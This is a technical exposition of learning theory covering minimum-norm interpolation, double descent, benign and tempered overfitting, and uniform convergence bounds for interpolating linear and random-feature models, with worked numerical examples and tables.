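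The n training inputs form the rows of a matrix X, and their labels form a vector y. If the number of parameters p is at least n and the rows are linearly independent, the equation Xw = y has a solution w for any labels. If p exceeds n, it has infinitely many, because adding a vector v with Xv = 0 changes no prediction on the training data, and such vectors form a space of p − n dimensions. With a single example, x = (1, 2) and y = 5, the weight vectors (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−95, 50) all fit exactly, but for the new input (1, 0) they predict 5, 1 and −95. How well the model predicts new inputs therefore depends on which exact fit the algorithm picks.

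### Gradient descent finds the shortest exact fit

Starting from w = 0, gradient descent on the squared error repeatedly adds tXᵀ(y − Xw) to w, for some step size t. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) includes a short proof that gradient descent converges to the minimum-norm interpolator. The proof is given below with the details filled in.

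1. Each update is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so w never leaves the space that they span.
2. Each update multiplies the vector of training errors by I − tXXᵀ. If t is at most 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ, this matrix shrinks every vector by at least a fixed factor, and the errors go to zero. Call the limit ŵ.
3. Any other exact fit has the form ŵ + v with Xv = 0. Then v is perpendicular to every training input, and so to ŵ. By Pythagoras, ‖ŵ + v‖² = ‖ŵ‖² + ‖v‖², so the other fit is longer.

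In the example with one input, every update points along (1, 2), and gradient descent converges to (1, 2), the shortest of the exact fits. The general formula is ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

The objective has no penalty on the weights. Gradient descent finds the shortest exact fit because of its starting point and the form of its updates, which makes this the simplest example of implicit bias. From a different starting point, it finds the exact fit closest to that point. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared norm, and its solution also approaches ŵ as the penalty coefficient goes to zero.

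The neural tangent kernel links this model to very wide networks. Training changes the weights of these networks only slightly, and the output is nearly linear in those changes, so each weight supplies one feature. Hastie and colleagues caution that the link holds only in this regime. Most networks learn their features during training, but in this model the features are given in advance.

### Test error on either side of p = n

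Take the simplest case, in which the features are independent and each has variance 1. Write A for ‖w*‖², the strength of the signal. Hastie and colleagues show that, as n and p grow with p/n tending to γ, the excess risk tends to

σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1, and A(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1

The term with A is the squared bias. Without noise, ŵ would be the projection of w* onto the span of the training inputs, which has n of the p dimensions. The inputs are distributed the same way in every direction, so the projection keeps on average a fraction n/p of the squared length of w* and loses the rest. The other term is the variance, the error from fitting noise. It equals σ² times the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹, whose expected value for Gaussian features is n/(p − n − 1).

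The table gives values for A = 5 and σ² = 1. Its last column applies to ridge regression with the best possible penalty.

| p/n | Squared bias | Variance | Excess risk | Excess risk, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 0 | unbounded | unbounded | 1.79 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10.00 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
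| 1.5 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 3.67 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 3.11 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.50 | 3.83 | 3.69 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 4.59 |

At p = n, only one weight vector fits the training data exactly, and it predicts poorly. The training inputs barely vary in some direction, so fitting the noise along that direction takes very large weights. Extra features let the fit use more, smaller weights, and the squared length of ŵ falls from 14.5 at p/n = 1.1 to 3.5 at p/n = 2. Test error falls while training error stays at zero, so the generalisation gap shrinks as p rises, whereas a bound that grows with p increases.

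The excess risk can be falling and still be high. Always predicting zero gives an excess risk of A, which is 5 here. The exact fit has twice that excess risk at p/n = 1.1. It beats the zero prediction only when p/n exceeds 1.25, and its excess risk is lowest at p/n = 1.81, where it is 3.47. The risk then rises towards 5 as p/n grows, because the training inputs span an ever smaller part of the space and ŵ misses most of the signal.

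If the signal is only as strong as the noise (A = 1), the excess risk keeps falling after the peak, from 10.1 at p/n = 1.1 to 1.01 at p/n = 10, but never drops below 1, the excess risk of predicting zero. The second descent in that case happens only because the weights shrink towards zero. Tuned ridge regression has no peak, and Hastie and colleagues prove that with such features it has lower risk than the minimum-norm fit at every p/n.

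Each row of the table describes a different problem, because w* always uses all p features. In practice, people usually add features to a fixed problem, and the features left out act as extra noise. Suppose the signal outside the first p features has strength 5(1 + p/n)^(−1.5), with A and σ² as before. The lowest excess risk is then 4.93 for p below n, and 4.33 for p above n, reached at about p = 3.5n. The best model is therefore overparameterised, but its excess risk is only 13% lower than that of predicting zero.

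Overparameterisation helps much more when the features carry overlapping information. Hastie and colleagues consider features that are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables on which the label depends, so each new feature adds information about the same variables. For natural settings of the model, the risk keeps falling as p increases beyond n, and when p/n is large, the best ridge penalty is zero.

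### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, named this shape double descent and found it in several kinds of model. Wilson traces the shape to work by Opper about three decades earlier.

One of the 2018 experiments used 10,000 MNIST digits and random Fourier features, which are sinusoidal functions of the pixel values with random frequencies. Least squares fitted only the weights on these features and chose the minimum-norm solution when there was more than one. As features were added, the test error first fell and then rose, following the classical U-shaped curve. It peaked when the number of features reached 10,000, equal to the number of digits, and the classifier had no predictive ability there. With more features, the error fell below the lowest point of the U. The Gaussian kernel machine, which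 corresponds to infinitely many features, did better than the classifier with any finite number of features.

Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to a smaller norm. A larger class contains more exact fits, so the smallest norm among them can only fall or stay the same. In their example with ten points on a line and random ReLU features, raising the number of features from 40 to 4,000 lowered the scaled norm from about 695 to 159 and made the fitted curve visibly smoother. A small norm helps only if the true function is smooth in the corresponding sense, as the poor isotropic results confirm.

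On this account, the U-shaped curve is correct only up to the interpolation threshold and doesn't give the full picture after that. The threshold can be only roughly predicted from the number of parameters. For a network with ten outputs trained on 4,000 images of digits, Belkin and colleagues found it near 40,000 weights (about 50 hidden units), which is one weight for each output on each example.

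Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, replaced parameter count with effective model complexity, the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches nearly zero training error. They conjecture that the peak occurs where this number is close to n. It depends on the training time as well as the network, so one can reach the peak in several ways:

- Making ResNets (a common type of convolutional network) wider on CIFAR-10 with label noise first raised and then lowered the test error.
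- Training a single large network for longer did the same, so that further training partly undid the overfitting.
- Adding data could move a fixed network into the critical region. Some transformers that translated German into English did worse after training on 18,000 examples than on 4,000.

*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) points out that adding training examples can also increase the excess risk in the linear model. With 1,000 features, A = 5 and σ² = 1, the formula gives an excess risk of 3.5 for 500 examples, 9.5 for 900 and 1.0 for 2,000.

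Label noise made the peaks in networks much stronger. Without it, ResNets showed only a plateau on CIFAR-10 but still a peak on CIFAR-100. Nakkiran and colleagues called their hypothesis informal because they had no principled cut-off for "nearly zero" and could not predict how wide the critical region would be. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), mathematicians can describe the peak rigorously for linear regression, random features and kernels, but there is still no complete theory for networks.

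The peak also depends on how the model is trained. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* reports it for networks trained without early stopping or regularisation. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that this dependence may be why studies of how language models improve with size generally do not find the peak. It also says that double descent has little direct practical relevance.

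Ridge regression with the best-tuned penalty avoids the peak because its estimate averages all weight vectors, weighted by their posterior probability under a Gaussian prior, rather than relying on a single exact fit. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, tried the corresponding average on convolutional networks. They used a noisy form of gradient descent to sample networks approximately from the posterior, then averaged the predicted class probabilities.

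With 20% label noise on CIFAR-10, ordinary SGD produced a clear peak in test loss, but the averaged predictor did not. With completely random labels, the SGD networks near the peak had a mean loss of 8.66. The averaged predictor had a loss of 2.30, which is ln 10, the loss from giving each of the ten classes equal probability. The SGD networks' excess loss comes entirely from confident predictions based on noise. However, the averaged predictor need not fit the training labels, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of averaging from the benefit of fitting less noise.

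### Which parameters to count

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, object that the horizontal axis of these plots combines two different quantities. The clearest example is decision trees, where Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to one tree and then, when it could grow no further, averaged more and more trees. When Curth and colleagues varied the two separately, adding leaves gave a U-shaped or steadily falling error curve, and adding trees only lowered the error. The second descent began wherever the experimenter switched from leaves to trees, so Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak.

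In minimum-norm linear regression, adding features has a different effect once the number of features, p, exceeds the number of training points, n. Up to p = n, each new feature adds a weight to fit. Beyond that, the fit makes the same predictions as ordinary least squares on n combined features, which are the principal directions of the training inputs. The number of fitted weights stays at n, and new features only improve the combinations. Curth and colleagues varied the number of weights and the number of original features separately, by fitting fewer than n combined features computed from a growing set of original ones. They produced second descents in test error in models that never interpolated, and error curves with several peaks.

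Curth and colleagues then looked for a single measure of complexity. All these methods predict with a weighted sum of training labels, Σ sᵢ(x)yᵢ. Their measure, the effective number of parameters, is n times the average of Σ sᵢ(x)² over a chosen set of inputs. For the k-nearest-neighbour rule it is n/k. For least squares, measured on the training inputs, it equals p up to p = n and stays at n for larger p. Measured on fresh inputs, it falls again once p exceeds n. When they plotted test error against this fresh-input measure, the double-descent curves became U-shaped.

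This preserves the classical picture partly by definition. If the noise has variance σ², a prediction at x has variance σ² Σ sᵢ(x)², so the effective number of parameters on fresh inputs is the variance times n/σ². In the isotropic table, it is 0.11n at both p/n = 0.1 and p/n = 10, but the excess risks are 0.11 and 4.61 respectively. The measure captures the noise in the predictions but not the signal the fit misses. The objection to raw parameter counts still holds. Curth and colleagues leave open whether a similar account works for deep networks.

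Their framework may also explain why earlier statisticians missed the second descent. Much of the classical theory concerns how well a model predicts new labels at the same fixed inputs it was trained on. An interpolating model predicts the training label at each of those inputs, so its expected squared error stays at 2σ² for every p ≥ n.

### How weak directions absorb the noise

With isotropic features, a very large p makes the noise harmless, but the fit also loses the signal. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) showed when the minimum-norm fit can keep the signal, fit every noisy label and still approach the lowest possible test error. This benign overfitting requires features with very unequal variances.

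Suppose we have 1,000 examples, each with ten strong features of variance 1 and a million weak features of variance 0.00001, and w* uses only the strong features.

1. The weak part of each training input has a squared length of about 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10, and the weak parts of different inputs are nearly perpendicular. Weights on the weak features can therefore reproduce any vector e of leftover errors, at a cost of about ‖e‖²/10 in squared norm.
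2. Minimising the total norm now amounts to choosing strong weights u that minimise ‖u‖² + ‖e‖²/10, where e is the error that u leaves on the training data. This is ridge regression on ten features with a penalty of 10. Each strong feature has a sum of squares near 1,000, so the penalty shrinks the strong weights by only about 1%.
3. The leftover errors are almost pure noise, and the weak weights reproduce them exactly on the training data. A new input has a weak part nearly perpendicular to all the stored ones, so the weak weights add a variance of only σ² × 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.001σ², to its prediction.

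Estimating the ten strong weights from 1,000 examples adds another 0.01σ² to the excess risk. The total is therefore about 0.011σ², apart from a tiny loss through shrinkage, even though the training error is zero. Ordinary least squares on the strong features alone would have had most of this excess risk too.

To state the general theorem, let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions. Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks for the directions after the first k:

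r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …)

Both equal the number of remaining directions when these have the same variance, and both are smaller when a few dominate. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant. It marks where the strong directions end and the weak ones begin. If k* is below a certain fraction of n, then with probability at least 1 − δ the excess risk is at most a constant times

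‖w*‖² λ₁ max( √(r₀/n), r₀/n, √(ln(1/δ)/n) ) + ln(1/δ) σ² ( k*/n + n/R_{k*} )

The first term bounds the error in recovering the signal, and it is small only if the total variance is small compared with nλ₁. In the second, k*/n is the error from estimating the strong directions, and n/R_{k*} is the error from fitting noise with the weak ones. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}), so this part of the bound cannot be much too large. In the example, r₉ is 11 and r₁₀ is 1,000,000, so k* = 10 for any moderate b. The bracket is then 0.01 + 0.001, the same as in the direct calculation.

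The spectrum λᵢ = 1/i² fails. The variances after the k-th add up to about 1/k, so r_k is about k and reaches bn only when k is about bn. There is therefore no small set of strong directions, and the excess risk stays above a fixed fraction of σ² however large n is. The spectrum λᵢ = 1/(i ln²(i + 1)) works, because r_k is about k ln k and k* is about bn/ln n. The excess risk then goes to zero, but only like 1/ln n, so halving it requires squaring the number of examples, for instance from a thousand to a million.

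For a fixed infinite spectrum, benign overfitting needs eigenvalues that decay barely fast enough to have a finite sum. Bartlett and colleagues regard data like the ten-feature example as more typical, with a finite number of dimensions well above n and a little variance in each. They do not apply the theorem to wide networks, because it assumes independent components and the features of a linearised network are not independent.

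The choice of norm matters too. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescales each weight's updates, can favour solutions with a small largest weight instead of a small sum of squares. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) gives conditions that cover such norms without assuming Gaussian features. For N weak features of variance v and a small, fixed number of strong ones, the guarantee for the ordinary squared norm requires vN to be much smaller than n, and n to be much smaller than N. The example satisfies this easily, with vN = 10, n = 1,000 and N = 1,000,000. For the largest-weight norm, the condition has vN² in place of vN. In the example vN² is ten million, so the guarantee no longer applies.

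They prove that benign overfitting can fail when the norm is the sum of absolute weights. If the features are random signs multiplied by constants, the excess risk can grow at least as fast as σ² ln n, even though earlier work had found benign overfitting for this norm with Gaussian features. In *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026) prove finite-sample bounds for the norms between these two extremes. They too find that the signal has to align with the strong features.

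### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

The spectrum 1/i² shows that an interpolating method can miss the optimum and still be useful. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) therefore sorts methods, including some that do not interpolate, by the limit of their test error as n grows and the distribution stays fixed.

| Type | Limiting test error in regression | Examples |
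|---|---|---|
| Benign | σ² | kernel regression with a ridge penalty, networks stopped early |
| Tempered | above σ² but finite | 1-nearest-neighbour rule, Laplacian kernel without a penalty, interpolating networks |
| Catastrophic | infinite | Gaussian kernel without a penalty, least squares at p = n |

In classification, catastrophic overfitting means predicting no better than guessing. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that interpolating schemes that average over neighbours can fall into any of the three classes of overfitting, depending on how local the average is.

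For kernel regression, which is linear regression on the kernel's own features, Mallinar and colleagues start from a formula that physicists and others derived by non-rigorous methods. It gives each direction a learnability Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), between 0 and 1, and without a penalty it chooses κ so that these add up to n. The test error is then approximately

n/(n − Σ Lᵢ²) × (σ² + the part of the signal not yet learned)

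With p equal eigenvalues, every Lᵢ is n/p, and the formula reproduces the isotropic result. For a fixed infinite spectrum, the unlearned signal disappears as n grows, leaving only σ² times its factor in the formula. If λᵢ = i^(−a) with a > 1, replacing the sums by integrals gives Σ Lᵢ² = n(1 − 1/a). The factor is then a, so the test error tends to aσ², which is 2σ² when λᵢ = 1/i². Simulations agreed closely with the prediction.

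The Laplacian kernel on D-dimensional inputs has a = 1 + 1/D, so its limiting excess risk is σ²/D, or a tenth of the noise variance in ten dimensions. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power, and its test error diverges as the sample grows. This limit may not matter for a real dataset, because Mallinar and colleagues found that with more input dimensions the divergence sets in only at larger sample sizes. That could explain why the two kernels did about equally well in the earlier MNIST experiments.

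*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) reviews several proofs that common kernels cannot interpolate benignly in a fixed dimension. It also cites an exception, in which adding a sharp spike to the kernel makes interpolation consistent, much as singular weights do for neighbour averages.

Neural networks trained to interpolation looked tempered in the experiments of Mallinar and colleagues. They trained ResNets to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping a share of the training labels, and measured the error on clean test labels. As the training set grew, the error settled above zero, at a level that rose by roughly one percentage point for each percentage point of flipped labels, as it does for the 1-nearest-neighbour rule. On photographs of the digits 0 and 1, networks whose training was stopped at the best moment approached zero error despite the flipped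 labels, but the same kind of network trained to interpolation did not. The datasets were of moderate size, and no theorem covers these networks.

Proofs of benign overfitting for networks mostly let the input dimension grow with the sample size, whereas a real task has a fixed dimension. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* cites a result on two-layer networks that learn a constant label with random flips. With n training examples, these networks overfit benignly when the dimension is at least of order n² ln n, which is about seven million for 1,000 examples, but only temperately in one dimension.

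*Deep lifts* (2026) bounds the risk of interpolating networks when an adversary corrupts a constant share of the labels. The bound levels off at a value proportional to that share. This is consistent with tempered overfitting but does not prove it, since an upper bound can level off while the risk keeps falling.

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) restates the distinction in terms of information. With 10% of labels flipped at random between two classes, the noise is 0.47 bits per example, and any interpolating classifier must store all of it. Benign and tempered methods store the same amount of noise and differ only in how much of it affects predictions at new inputs.

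## What uniform convergence can prove about minimum-norm regression

The test error of the minimum-norm fit is known, so theorists can check any bound against it. To prove that the fit is consistent, meaning that its excess risk goes to zero, a bound on its generalisation gap must tend to exactly the noise variance σ². An extra factor of 2, harmless in most of learning theory, would make the bound tend to 2σ², which is too large to prove consistency.

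Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, quote a 2019 talk in which Mikhail Belkin said that no uniform bounds have constants this tight, "and no reason they should exist". They tested this on a model with a few signal features of variance 1 and many junk features, all Gaussian. The junk features do not affect the label, and their variances add up to λ. For each sample size n, the number of junk features goes to infinity, and λ grows more slowly than n.

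The earlier example with ten strong features and a million weak ones is of this kind, with n = 1,000 and λ = 10. Let w* have length 1 and σ² = 1. Always predicting zero has a test error of 2, and the minimum-norm fit ŵ has a test error of about 1.011. The squared length of ŵ is about ‖w*‖² + σ²(n − 10)/λ = 100, and nearly all of it comes from fitting noise.

### A norm ball contains bad predictors

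The obvious hypothesis class is the ball of all weight vectors of length at most 10, the length of ŵ. We can construct a predictor in this ball with a large generalisation gap.

1. Pick one signal feature. There are so many junk features that some unit vector v of junk weights reproduces this feature's values on the training inputs, scaled down by √(λ/n) = 0.1. On new inputs, v contributes almost nothing.
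2. Start from w*, add 9/√2 ≈ 6.4 to the weight on the signal feature, and subtract 6.4v from the junk weights. The result has length at most 1 + 9 = 10.
3. On new inputs, the predictions are wrong by 6.4 times the feature's value, which gives a test error of 1 + 40.5 = 41.5. On the training data, the junk weights cancel a tenth of each mistake, so the training error is about 1 + 0.81 × 40.5 = 33.8.

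Any bound on the gap over this ball must therefore be at least 7.7, although predicting zero has a test error of only 2. With 10,000 examples and the same λ, the construction gives a gap of about 29, because ŵ is longer and the ball has to grow with it. The gap grows like σ²√(n/λ).

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro proved that the largest two-sided gap over the ball goes to infinity, and expected the one-sided gap to do the same. The predictor above confirms their expectation, since its test error exceeds its training error. Centring the ball on w* does not help.

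### No fixed set is good enough for a two-sided bound

A better-chosen class might exclude such predictors, so the same paper applies Nagarajan and Kolter's argument to the predictors that the algorithm outputs on typical samples. Reversing the sign of every junk feature while keeping the labels gives the equally likely second sample that the argument requires. The fit to this sample has the same signal weights as the fit to the first, but its junk weights have the opposite signs.

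To fit the original sample, the junk weights need to contribute e, the errors left by the signal weights. The reversed junk weights contribute −e instead, so the reversed fit is off by 2e and its error on the original sample is about 4σ². Its test error is about σ², so the two-sided gap is at least about 3σ². As in the linear classifier example, leaving out unlucky samples does not help.

The theorem covers any consistent interpolating algorithm whose signal weights do not depend on the signs of the junk features. One example is the algorithm that picks the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights. But the result is weaker than the one for norm balls. If the signal is strong enough that predicting zero has a test error well above 3σ², the theorem rules out a two-sided bound that proves consistency, but not one that proves the algorithm does better than predicting zero.

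### Bounding only the predictors that fit exactly

The bad predictor in the norm ball has a training error of 33.8, so a learner that fits the data exactly would not choose it. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro therefore considered only the predictors in the ball with zero training error. They proved that if the ball's radius is α times the length of ŵ, the largest test error among these predictors tends to α²σ².

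Every exact fit has the form ŵ + v, where v changes no prediction on the training data and is perpendicular to ŵ. In a ball of radius B, v therefore has squared length at most B² − ‖ŵ‖². To raise the test error, v must change the weight on a signal feature and include junk weights that cancel the effect on the training predictions. Junk weights of unit length can reproduce only a tenth of a signal feature on the training data, so cancelling a change of 1 takes junk weights of length 10. The total squared length is then 1² + 10² = 101, so each unit of squared length adds at most about 1/101 to the test error, or roughly λ/n.

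The largest test error is then about

σ² + (λ/n)(α² − 1)‖ŵ‖² ≈ σ² + (α² − 1)σ² = α²σ²

because ‖ŵ‖² is about σ²n/λ. An interpolator 10% longer than necessary has a test error of at most about 1.21σ². One that is longer by only a fixed amount is still consistent, since ‖ŵ‖ itself goes to infinity.

At α = 1 the set contains only ŵ, so the bound is just its test error. The larger sets matter because practical algorithms rarely find the exact minimum-norm solution. The result also shows that these fits work because they combine a small norm with interpolation, and that neither is enough by itself.

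### The Gaussian-width bound

The proof for junk features relies on a special structure. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the result to Gaussian inputs with any covariance and to any compact set K of weight vectors. They measure the size of K by its Gaussian width,

W = E[ max over w in K of |w·x| ]

where x is a new input. Leaving out lower-order terms, they proved that with high probability every w in K with zero training error satisfies

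R(w) ≤ W²/n

The proof uses a comparison theorem that Yehoram Gordon published in 1985, now called the Gaussian minmax theorem.

1. Write v = w − w*. An exact fit satisfies Xv = ε, where ε is the vector of label noise. Let s² be the average of (v·x)² over new inputs, so that R(w) = σ² + s². The task is to find the largest s² that these n random equations allow.
2. Gordon's theorem replaces the random matrix X with two random vectors. One is a single fresh input h, and the other, g, has n standard Gaussian entries. The equations become the single condition ‖sg − ε‖ ≤ h·v. An upper bound that holds with high probability for this easier problem also holds for the original.
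3. In high dimensions g and ε are nearly perpendicular, so ‖sg − ε‖² is about n(s² + σ²), which is nR(w). The condition therefore gives nR(w) ≤ (h·v)². The right-hand side is at most about W², because h·w* is usually negligible.

For a ball of radius B, the width is at most B√(E‖x‖²). Squaring this and dividing by n gives a bound of 100 × 20/1,000 = 2 in the example. This is about twice the true test error, because the ten signal features contribute half of the typical squared length of an input. Koehler and colleagues avoid this overestimate by treating the k strongest directions separately. Only the total variance V of the remaining directions then enters the bound, which becomes B²V/n = 100 × 10/1,000 = 1.00. The true test error is 1.011, and a correction factor of 1 plus a multiple of √(k/n) covers the difference.

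That multiple can be as large as 66 in their theorem. With this constant, ten strong directions and 95% confidence, the theorem applies only when n exceeds about 100,000. The bound is tight in the limit, but it gives no guarantee for the 1,000 examples here.

To apply the bound to ŵ, one also needs to know how long ŵ is. Koehler and colleagues showed that its length is at most about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/V), provided that the weak directions have an effective rank much larger than n. Substituting this for B gives

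R(ŵ) ≤ (σ + ‖w*‖√(V/n))²

again up to a factor that tends to 1. The right-hand side tends to σ² if k/n, ‖w*‖²V/n and n divided by the effective rank all go to zero. These are the conditions for benign overfitting from the earlier direct analysis, slightly relaxed because V excludes the strong directions. The rate is a little worse, with √(k/n) in place of k/n.

The theorem also applies to other norms. Koehler and colleagues used it to give what they believe is the first proof that the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights can be consistent on noisy Gaussian data. The number of junk features must grow faster than exponentially in n.

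### Optimistic rates

Many useful fits do not interpolate, for instance because of a ridge penalty or early stopping. Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, covered them with a bound that holds for every w at once. Leaving out lower-order terms again, it is

√R(w) ≤ √R̂(w) + ‖w‖√(V/n)

Such a bound is called optimistic because it is tighter when the training error is small. With zero training error, it reduces to the bound for interpolators. An earlier optimistic bound, by Nathan Srebro, Karthik Sridharan and Ambuj Tewari, had a factor of 200,000 ln³ n where this one has 1.

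*Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2023) explains why the square roots appear. Rademacher complexity controls the gap between training and test error when the loss changes at a limited rate. The squared loss has no such limit, but its square root does, so the complexity controls the gap between the square roots of the errors.

The bound holds even for the bad predictor in the norm ball. Its root training error is 5.8 and the norm term is at most 1, so its root test error is at most 6.8, and the true value is 6.4. The ordinary gap between test and training error looks large only because squaring magnifies differences between large errors.

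The bound also explains why the amount of noise a model fits can have almost no effect on its test error. Suppose a model fits the signal and a fraction f of the noise in each training label. Its root training error is (1 − f)σ. The weak weights that fit the noise have length fσ√(n/V), so the norm term is about fσ. The two terms add up to about σ, and the test error is about σ², for every f from 0 to 1.

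The paper proves this for least-squares fits under any norm limit of at least ‖w*‖, provided the conditions for benign overfitting hold. In a simulation with 600 examples and 12,000 junk features, the test error of ridge regression was roughly flat over the same range, and the bound stayed close to it.

A sharper form of the bound also works where overfitting is not benign. In the isotropic example with A = 5, σ² = 1 and p/n = 2, the simple norm bound on the test error is 7, while the sharper bound is 4.5, the exact limit of the test error. With fewer features than examples, the sharper bound recovers the known test error of ordinary least squares.

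For ordinary least squares with p/n fixed, the test error differs from its limit by an amount of order n^(−1/2), but the bound's error term shrinks more slowly, at order n^(−1/4). *Optimistic Rates* proves that no uniform argument based only on the size of the training error can improve on that rate in general.

### Bounds that depend only on the learned predictor

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, proved a result that seems to contradict these successes. It applies to any bound on the excess risk that depends only on the learned predictor, the sample size n and the failure probability δ, holds for all sub-Gaussian distributions of a fixed scale (those with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's), and doesn't get much worse when the sample grows slightly. For some distributions with Gaussian inputs, the excess risk of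 the minimum-norm fit falls at least as fast as 1/√n, yet for most n the bound stays above a positive constant with probability at least 1/2.

The proof constructs two distributions that cannot be distinguished using the learned predictor. The first has Gaussian inputs on which overfitting is benign, with n = 1,000. The second, Q, is built from 2,000 inputs drawn from the first. Each draw from Q picks one of these inputs at random and attaches a fresh noisy label. A sample of 1,386 draws from Q contains about 1,000 distinct inputs, of which about 693 occur exactly once. At each of those 693, the fit reproduces a single noisy label, so its expected squared error on a fresh label is 2σ². These inputs make up about 35% of Q, so the excess risk is at least 0.35σ².

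The minimum-norm fit depends only on the distinct inputs and the average label at each. Let P have the original Gaussian inputs, with labels averaged in the same random way. About 1,000 examples from P then produce the same distribution of learned predictors as the sample from Q, but on P new inputs almost never coincide with old ones and overfitting is benign. A bound valid on Q must be large there, so it must also be large on P, because the learned predictors have the same distribution. Randomising the sample sizes makes the two distributions match exactly, and the condition on how the bound changes with n accounts for the larger sample from Q.

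Unlike Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem, this one concerns guarantees of good performance, and it applies to any method of proving the bound. But Koehler and colleagues point out that it does not cover bounds that use the training error or the noise level. In the example, the training error distinguishes P from Q. It is zero on P but about 0.28σ² on Q, because no predictor can match two different labels at the same input. The Gaussian-width bound also limits the whole test error, not the excess risk, and a learner who does not know σ² cannot convert one into the other.

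### The exact gap with random features

The junk-features model requires choosing the number and scale of the junk features. In *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, Yang, Bai and Mei (2021) studied a setting closer to a neural network. The inputs are uniform on a sphere in d dimensions, and the label is a linear function of the input, with or without noise. The model is a two-layer network whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so only the output weights are trained. They derived formulas for the largest one-sided gap over a norm ball, the largest test error among interpolators in the ball, and the test error of the minimum-norm fit. The formulas hold as n, d and the number of features grow in proportion.

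The table gives the factor by which each quantity changes when n/d grows tenfold, in the limit of many features and for large n/d. The squared radius of the ball is a fixed multiple of ‖ŵ‖², such as 1.5‖ŵ‖². With label noise, the figures are for the excess over the noise variance.

| Quantity | Without label noise | With label noise |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap over the norm ball | × 0.32 | × 3.2 |
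| Largest test error among interpolators | × 0.1 | × 1 |
| Test error of the minimum-norm fit | × 0.01 | × 0.1 |

With noise, the norm-ball bound grows without limit because the squared length of ŵ grows in proportion to n/d. The bound for interpolators stays finite but does not prove consistency, possibly because of the size of the ball. In the junk-features model, multiplying the squared radius by 1.5 gives a limit of 1.5σ², so one would expect a constant excess. Koehler and colleagues note that the excess might vanish as the ball shrinks towards ‖ŵ‖. Without noise, both uniform bounds correctly go to zero, but too slowly.

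Yang, Bai and Mei obtained these rates by fitting straight lines to numerical values of their formulas, which rest on two unproved assumptions about random matrices. Both bounds correctly tracked the benefit of extra features, falling towards their limits at the same rate as the test error.

The results are compatible because they allow the bounds to use different information and cover different distributions.

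| Bound | What it may depend on | Direction | Data | Result with label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All predictors in a norm ball | the length of ŵ | either | Gaussian junk features | goes to infinity |
| Any set fixed in advance | the distribution and the algorithm | two-sided | Gaussian junk features | at least 3σ² |
| Interpolators up to α times as long as ŵ | length and zero training error | the same in both | Gaussian junk features | α²σ² |
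| Gaussian width and optimistic rates | length or width, covariance and training error | upper bound on test error | Gaussian inputs, linear signal | σ² if overfitting is benign |
| Model-dependent bounds | the learned predictor, n and δ | upper bound on excess risk | must hold for all sub-Gaussian data of a fixed scale | sometimes above a constant when the excess risk goes to zero |
| Interpolators with random features | length and zero training error | the same in both | inputs on a sphere | finite, but not tight |

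### Whether this is still uniform convergence

The usual definition of uniform convergence fixes the class before the sample is drawn. The set of interpolators depends on the sample, so on a strict reading a bound over it is not uniform convergence, and Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem does not apply to it. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro concede that such a bound uses a weaker notion of uniform convergence but argue that this notion is standard. Vapnik used it in 1982 and Valiant in 1984 for problems where some predictor in the class makes no errors, and one textbook introduces the term "uniform convergence bound" with this case. The bound for a finite class with zero training error, (ln M + ln(1/δ))/n, is of the same kind.

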